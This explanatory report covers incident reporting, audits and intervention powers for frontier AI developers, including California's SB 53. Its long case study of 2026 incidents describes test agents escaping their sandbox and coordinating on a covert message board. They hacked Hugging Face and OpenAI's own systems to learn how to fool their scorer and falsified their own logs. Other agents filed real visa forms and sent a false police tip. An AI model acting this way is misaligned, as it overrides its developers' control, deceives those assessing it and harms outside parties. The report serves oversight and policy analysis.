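# Mandatory incident reporting, auditing and regulatory intervention powers for advanced AI developers

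## What incident reporting, audits, security rules and intervention powers are

Governments have begun regulating the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laws and bills differ, but they draw on the same four tools: a duty to report incidents to a public authority, an audit by an outside organisation, security requirements for the models, and a power for the authority to restrict or stop a model. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The United States has no federal law of this kind. In November 2026, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or shutdown mechanisms. None had become law.

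### The problem

A developer can see its model's training, test results and failures, but outsiders rely on what it chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, illustrates this gap with the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about a model's risks, 31% for what the developer does to reduce them, and 15% for the model's effects once people use it. These grades measure openness, not safety. They predate the Californian and European disclosure duties, so they show roughly what companies disclosed voluntarily.

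A cyberattack on a hospital, or a biological weapon built with a model's help, would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. This makes the gap matter more, because these people can't take their business elsewhere as customers could. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's statute, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. A developer pays the whole cost of preventing such an event but would bear only part of the loss.

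### Four tools

Incident reporting is how an authority learns what went wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as either an event that caused harm or a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. It also traces the steps that lead up to a near miss. In a hypothetical case, a badly configured firewall on a test machine is a hazard. Running an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) on that machine turns the hazard into a situation. The result is a near miss if the agent reaches the internet but an engineer cuts the connection in time, and a harm event if the agent breaks into a hospital's network first. Reports are still needed after careful testing before release, because some abilities come to light only when a model is in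 use.

An audit checks whether a developer does what it says it does by comparing its practices with a stated standard, whereas an evaluation tests the model itself. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that California's 2026 laws on auditors define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The argument for using an outsider is familiar from accounting. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind one of those laws, told reporters that industry cannot "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. She also warned that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’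 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues reserve the term "third party" for people free of commercial and contractual ties to the developer, and call hired testers second-party contractors. Many "independent" auditors would not qualify as third parties under that definition, so the rules on who may audit whom matter a great deal.

Security rules deal with theft and escape. A thief would want the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Escape is the newer worry. The EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems as an insider threat, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A model can also do damage without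 moving its weights, by using an internet connection to break into someone else's computers. After agents did this during tests in 2026, OpenAI asked California for rules to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Intervention powers determine who, other than the developer, can stop a model. The mildest power is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. With stronger powers, an authority can order the company to fix a fault, limit who may use a model, or shut the model down. A shutdown order works only if the company is able to comply. The recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 would therefore require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their own models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown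 in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

A hypothetical developer, Kestrel, illustrates how the tools depend on one another. One of its AI agents, while working on internal software, turns off the log of its own commands and opens an account with an outside cloud provider. Kestrel reports this to the authority and says the agent had no way to reach the model weights. The authority requests information and obtains the latest audit, which is four months old. The auditor had found that the barrier Kestrel promised between agents and weights existed on only two of its five computing clusters. This gives the authority grounds to doubt Kestrel's claim, and it orders the company to suspend the agent until the barrier is in place on all five.

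The sequence fails if any one of the tools is missing. Without the report, the authority would have no reason to investigate, and without the audit, it would have to rely on Kestrel's own account of the barrier. If no security rule had obliged Kestrel to promise a barrier, the auditor would have had nothing to measure, and if somebody had already copied the weights, an order to Kestrel would not stop the copy from running. If the authority had no power to issue the order, it would know about the danger but could only publish a warning.

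### Whom the laws cover

Legislators want to cover only the few companies developing the most advanced AI, and they need tests that a company can apply to itself. They usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The American state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model made with more than 10^26 operations. California places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, keeps the compute test but sets its higher tiers by spending on AI development over the preceding 36 months, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, puts the "large" tier at more than $50 million in revenue and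 at least $1 billion in such spending.

Two imaginary companies show what difference the choice makes.

| | Aldine | Birchwood |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7 × 10^25 in the original run, then 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^26 in one run |
| Revenue last year | $120 million, plus $500 million at its parent company | $90 million, no affiliates |
| AI development spending over 36 months, affiliates included | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
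| Status in California | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Status under the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |

Aldine's original training run is below the compute threshold. But California's statute also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward), which brings the total to 7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26, so Aldine has a frontier model. Aldine's own sales are modest, but the statute also counts the revenue of affiliates, including a parent company, and $620 million is over the revenue threshold.

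Birchwood has a much bigger model and relies on investors' money. In California it must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it need not publish a safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large frontier developers, so it would not apply to Birchwood even if the company failed to report an incident. If Birchwood's sales jumped to $600 million in 2027, it would become "large" in January 2028, because the test uses the previous calendar year's figures. The federal bill reverses the two companies' positions because it measures their spending on AI rather than mainly their sales. In Europe the threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and both companies would be over it if they offered their models there.

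None of these measures tracks danger directly. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary", and they give a reason to expect the compute test to become less useful over time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling. Developers also get better results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, but California's definition counts only the compute used in training. The legislature anticipated some of this by requiring a state department to advise each year, from January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered and whether outsiders can check.

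### Trigger, deadline, recipient, confidentiality, sanction

A law that requires incident reporting must define which incidents trigger a report. A definition limited to deaths and injuries would keep the authority from learning about near misses that might have warned it, while one that included every odd behaviour would produce more reports than its staff could handle. California's definition focuses heavily on harm that has already happened, and the extent of that focus began to matter in practice in 2026.

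Deadlines for reporting an incident range from 24 hours to 15 days. California gives a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report any other incident. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. New York allows 72 hours. In the EU, the deadline depends on the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. A first report written to a short deadline contains little detail, so the EU's Code requires follow-ups at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

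Incident reports can go to an emergency agency, as in California, or a specialised office, as in the EU. They can also go to a body with no power to punish anyone. In American aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to write down what happened, but it also keeps that information from the public and other developers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals once a year.

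In their review of incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, Wei and Heim distinguish between two aims, learning from accidents and holding someone accountable for them. Sanctions bring these aims into conflict. One system can in theory serve both, but such systems are rare in practice because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest separate channels, such as a voluntary one for industry staff and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to a regulator's audit. Legislators can also offer a safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report promptly. Mandatory reporting reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the developer is still the first to decide whether an event meets the definition.

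### Disclosure or a required level of safety

A law can require a developer to tell the public how it manages risk, or to keep risk below some level. Building codes do the second. Bommasani and colleagues cite California's limit of 7.5 inches on the height of a stair. SB 53 mostly does the first, leaving companies to choose their own practices. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) contrasts it with SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have created new liability for harms and required developers to be able to shut down their models.

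It goes further than disclosure, because a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes that framework, so it can lower its risk of a violation by promising little, and an auditor who checks only compliance could pass a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act is meant to close this gap for the biggest companies. Under the bill text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) released, a licensed organisation would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. Somebody must then decide what is acceptable, and Newsom's advisers would give that job to the state, which would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

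The Californian argument for starting with disclosure is called "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues introduced it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops it into a guide to implementing SB 53. The argument's proponents start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that legislating early may entrench an ineffective policy, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, proponents argue that the law should let them design their own safeguards and make them disclose the evidence. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims, and legislators would use the findings to write stricter or better-targeted laws. Some of the report's contributors now have a stake in the outcome. Since completing their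 work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Critics of detailed regulation give more weight to the risk that rules will become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, also warns against writing rules and "freezing them in place". It wants competing licensed verifiers who can keep improving their methods. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece, illustrates a risk of this approach. It imagines a market in which only three firms qualify to inspect and each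 appointment takes nine months, a delay that would keep new developers out as effectively as a ban.

Early rules may lock in poor practices, but so may early inaction. Bommasani and colleagues argue from the internet's history that technical choices persist long after their risks become plain, so governments should act while practices are still easy to change. If legislators hold back, companies' habits become the standard by default. SB 53 may speed this up, since it requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Whether disclosure prevents this depends heavily on verification, where California has moved more slowly. Its 2026 laws regulate who may audit an AI company but do not require any company to hire an auditor. Ziosi and colleagues concede that the state still needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that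 the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

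## The Hugging Face breach and the other AI agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No one had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not know about it until 20 July. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Other cases from 2026, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, have since become public, but the Hugging Face breach is by far the best documented. Its record, most of which comes from OpenAI, makes it possible to trace almost day by day what people at each company knew.

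### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI trained and tested its agents in closed environments. It intended most of them to work alone and many to have no internet access, but they installed software from a shared internal service. According to the company's August technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this service on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had also found an unintended route to the internet. That same day, more than six weeks before the breach, agents in an unrelated research run used publicly available login tokens to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a link between the two events.

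In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. The model that later led the attack was partly trained while the board and the internet route were available. OpenAI's shorter companion to its technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that agents in one of the training runs behind this model increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do the same during testing. If so, an investigation in May might have changed what the model learned as well as closing a security hole.

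The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the service out. They then took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and told the software's maker about a flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had regained internet access and had a new message board.

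OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days before the incident. The people who decided whether to resume testing therefore lacked information that others in the company had. This is a problem for any law whose deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident. One could date OpenAI's discovery that its agents were getting out to late May, 27 June or 5 July, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

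### The attack, and how each company found out

In ExploitGym, a model must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat and used the board to pool what they found.

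On 10 July an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The break-in began the next day, a Saturday. By 13 July agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. They also used, as staging posts, accounts and applications that belonged to customers of other services.

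Hugging Face detected the attack with an alert system that uses a language model to sort real signals from routine noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, but that the company did not know which model powered the agents. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

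Hugging Face's investigators wanted an AI model to help reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands because the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The outside researchers whom OpenAI later invited had the same trouble with OpenAI's filters until the company lifted them. A public authority investigating such an incident would probably face this problem too.

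OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials. Agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and, Axios reported, could read 956 secrets stored there. There was no sign of a link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared evidence and worked out that they were investigating the same attack.

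The alert that led OpenAI to discover its connection to the breach was therefore about an attack on OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover this, or Hugging Face might have had to find the connection alone. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but hard to give much weight, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. A new procedure addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

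The public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack. It was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 28 July OpenAI added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, its staff described the message board and its origins in May. The technical report followed on 26 August, but it still did not include the exact prompt that the agents had received, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

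It is less clear when OpenAI told any authority. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which relays the statement, gives no date. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency agency said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State attorneys general then used their general powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, others asked the company to preserve documents, and California's announced an investigation.

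### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine how its agents had behaved. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their work. OpenAI did not pay the team but gave it roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

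The team counted about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those 700 were runs of one internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

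METR's most useful finding corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, well before the attack. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's explanation might lead an investigator to conclude that companies should hide their answer keys better, whereas METR's finding points to agents willing to attack an outsider to deceive whoever is assessing them.

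Some agents also experimented with falsifying the logs of their own actions. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained faked entries, all of them small tests. It found no sign of larger deception but could not rule it out. Any authority that relies on a developer's logs will have to consider whether the agents could have altered them.

What the investigators learned depended on how much OpenAI chose to show them. They originally planned to spend two days on site, and on the first two visits they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check whether the new set was complete, METR drew 100 board messages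 at random and looked for the run that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is a good test because it would have exposed a selection that left out many of the most active agents. METR says the return visits led it to revise its report significantly.

METR acknowledges that relying on AI reviewers is a weakness of the analysis. Three people could not read all of the more than 1,000 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The reviewing agents made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent failed to make clear that an act involving stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. METR did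 not see any reviewing agent lie, but it is not confident that it would have noticed.

The agreed scope also limited the investigation. OpenAI restricted it to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, which may be why Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The parties settled on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also left aside how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, and whether the company had investigated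 and responded properly.

The dates and the exclusions prevented the investigators from examining OpenAI's own decisions. The alert of 27 June fell within the 18 days, but they could not assess the choice to let the test continue. What the internal team saw in May was also outside the dates. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to validate key findings in that report, but OpenAI had engaged it, so it counts as a second-party contractor under the terms used in the California report on frontier policy. The account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore still depends mainly on OpenAI's own statements. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organisational failures.

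OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it says so. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. They say this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern.

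METR had described a fuller investigation shortly before it signed the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones for the motives behind the behaviour and the training conditions that had produced those motives. Independent researchers would ideally do this work or at least review it. At OpenAI, they were able to study the motives but not the training. Even so, three outsiders corrected an important part of a developer's account in six days, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access. OpenAI did not let them assess its management, so it remains untested whether outsiders could also do that.

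### Other incidents of the same year

OpenAI had other incidents besides the Hugging Face breach. KQED reported that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, the company disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. Mission Local, citing the Reuters report, says this incident had not been disclosed before.

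Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Software planted by one model ran on 15 systems. By late August, Meta had also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

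Two further Anthropic cases involved no hacking in the usual sense. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The August applications are worrying because they suggest that the company either had not noticed the May ones or had not fixed their cause. In the other case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

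A law written for cyberattacks would fit these events badly, since nobody hacked the model and it did not break into anything. Voluntary guidance that three federal agencies issued in October fits them better. It covers any "super intelligence control incident", which Hoefer explains as an agent, without being told to, doing something serious that undermines its operator's safeguards or human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The message board and internet access that an OpenAI team saw in late May would probably have met that definition, weeks before anyone broke into Hugging Face. The White House's new task force on advanced AI went further than the guidance in October and said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

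### How long it took

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above give no date or name.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Authority knew | Public knew | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board and internet access | From 12 May | Late May (one team); 27 June (on-call staff) | — | 5 August | A team at OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI, — | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face |
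| OpenAI: attack on its own infrastructure | 13–19 July | 19 July | — | 5 August | OpenAI's monitoring |
| OpenAI: escape and GitHub post | — | — | — | 20 July | — |
| OpenAI: German website | May | — | — | September, from Reuters | — |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | — |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May and August | — | From Anthropic, — | October | — |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |
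| Meta: outside systems | — | — | — | By 26 August | — |

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach three days after it ended, because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to publish. News of the other incidents often took months when it had to come from the developer or journalists. About ten weeks passed between the late-May sighting at OpenAI and the Black Hat talk. At least three months passed between the first of Anthropic's intrusions and the company's announcement, and at least as long between the events on the German website and the Reuters report.

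These delays had different causes, and a reporting deadline would shorten only some of them. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip and then perhaps two weeks to tell the police. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the second delay, and better monitoring would have helped more. At OpenAI in May and June, monitoring produced warnings, but the process for passing them on to the people who could stop the tests failed. In the German website case, nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these problems caused the delay, because the published accounts don't establish when the company knew.

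The table is a poor guide to how common such incidents are or how long companies usually take to disclose them. Suppose ten incidents happen in May, and the companies involved announce six within a month and the other four after a year. An average delay calculated in August would include only the six and come out at under a month, while the true average would be several times higher. Incidents that nobody ever detects or discloses would not be counted. The table also doesn't show which company is the most dangerous, because a developer that monitors well and regularly publishes what it finds will fill more rows than one that never looks for incidents.

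Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. As Hoefer points out, a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Good evidence suggests that many incidents never make the news. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The same month, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had had none. Meta made its own disclosure within about five weeks.

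## California's SB 53 and the definition of a reportable incident

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but state officials concluded that the breach did not qualify. They applied a definition of fewer than a hundred words, which legislators settled on in 2025 after Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill.

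### The vetoed bill and what survived of it

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and switching off every copy it controlled. From 2026 the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted audit report and show the Attorney General the full version on request. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

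OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", Mission Local reported, and in September 2024 he vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes his veto message. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether systems were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

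SB 53 still selects models by computing power and sorts their developers by revenue, so it does little to address the objection about small models. It addresses the demand for evidence much more directly, since most of its duties require developers to produce information. Incident reports are an obvious source of that information, so the definition of an incident matters a lot.

The new bill kept the compute threshold, the published safety protocol (now called a framework), incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The July 2025 draft still required annual audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the requirement was removed by September. According to the committee's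 later analysis, amendments made "to address opposition concerns" also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

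### Four clauses

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event that meets any one of them qualifies. The short names in the table are not in the statute.

| Clause | What must happen | Harm required | Evaluations excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury | No |
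| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | None | Only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" |

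Under the weights clause, theft alone is not reportable. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the clause would not require the developer to report it until somebody used the copy to hurt someone, and the developer might have no way of knowing that this had happened. A separate chapter of SB 53, which protects employees who raise concerns, uses a wider version of the clause that also covers property damage. That version helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not affect what a company must report.

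The catastrophe clause is narrower than its dollar figure suggests, because it covers only three kinds of conduct by a model: providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

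The loss-of-control clause doesn't define loss of control, but it applies only when someone is hurt. If an agent escapes and destroys business records worth $900 million without hurting anyone, this clause doesn't apply. The catastrophe clause doesn't apply either, because the damage is under $1 billion. If the same agent destroys a few records at a clinic and a patient is injured as a result, the developer must report it.

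The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and the only one that mentions evaluations. Press coverage of the breach was often unclear about the second point.

### Deadlines, and what the state receives

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The 24-hour rule for alerting the police or another authority to imminent danger is flawed because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Under three of the definition's four clauses, that means serious harm has already happened.

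The committee's analysis of the bill gives the discovery that a model helped develop a bioweapon as an example of an incident that a developer would have to report immediately. But under the wording that became law, the developer would not have to report it until the weapon caused harm, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the process. A responsible company would presumably call the police anyway.

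The report is short and gives the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. Members of the public can also file reports through the same portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places the portal under the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

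The reports are confidential, but the Office and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office must also send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual report. It will be of little use if developers file few incident reports or none, because readers won't be able to tell whether no incidents occurred or companies did not report them.

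Even without an incident, a large developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must explain how it manages such risks, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. If OpenAI had assessed the message board that one of its teams saw in May for catastrophic risk, a summary could have warned the state before July. Outsiders can't check whether one did, because the summaries are confidential. The duty covers only assessments that the company has made, so the summaries will not include a problem that its risk assessors never hear about.

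### The Hugging Face breach under each clause

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the breach fell below the threshold for a report. This is easy to confirm for three of the four clauses.

Neither the weights clause nor the loss-of-control clause applies, because nobody has reported a death or injury. This is true whatever the agents had access to, and even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of them. The conduct matches the catastrophe clause almost exactly, because the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack that no human was supervising. But the known damage consists of stolen credentials, copied code repositories and cleanup costs, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a total near the $1 billion threshold.

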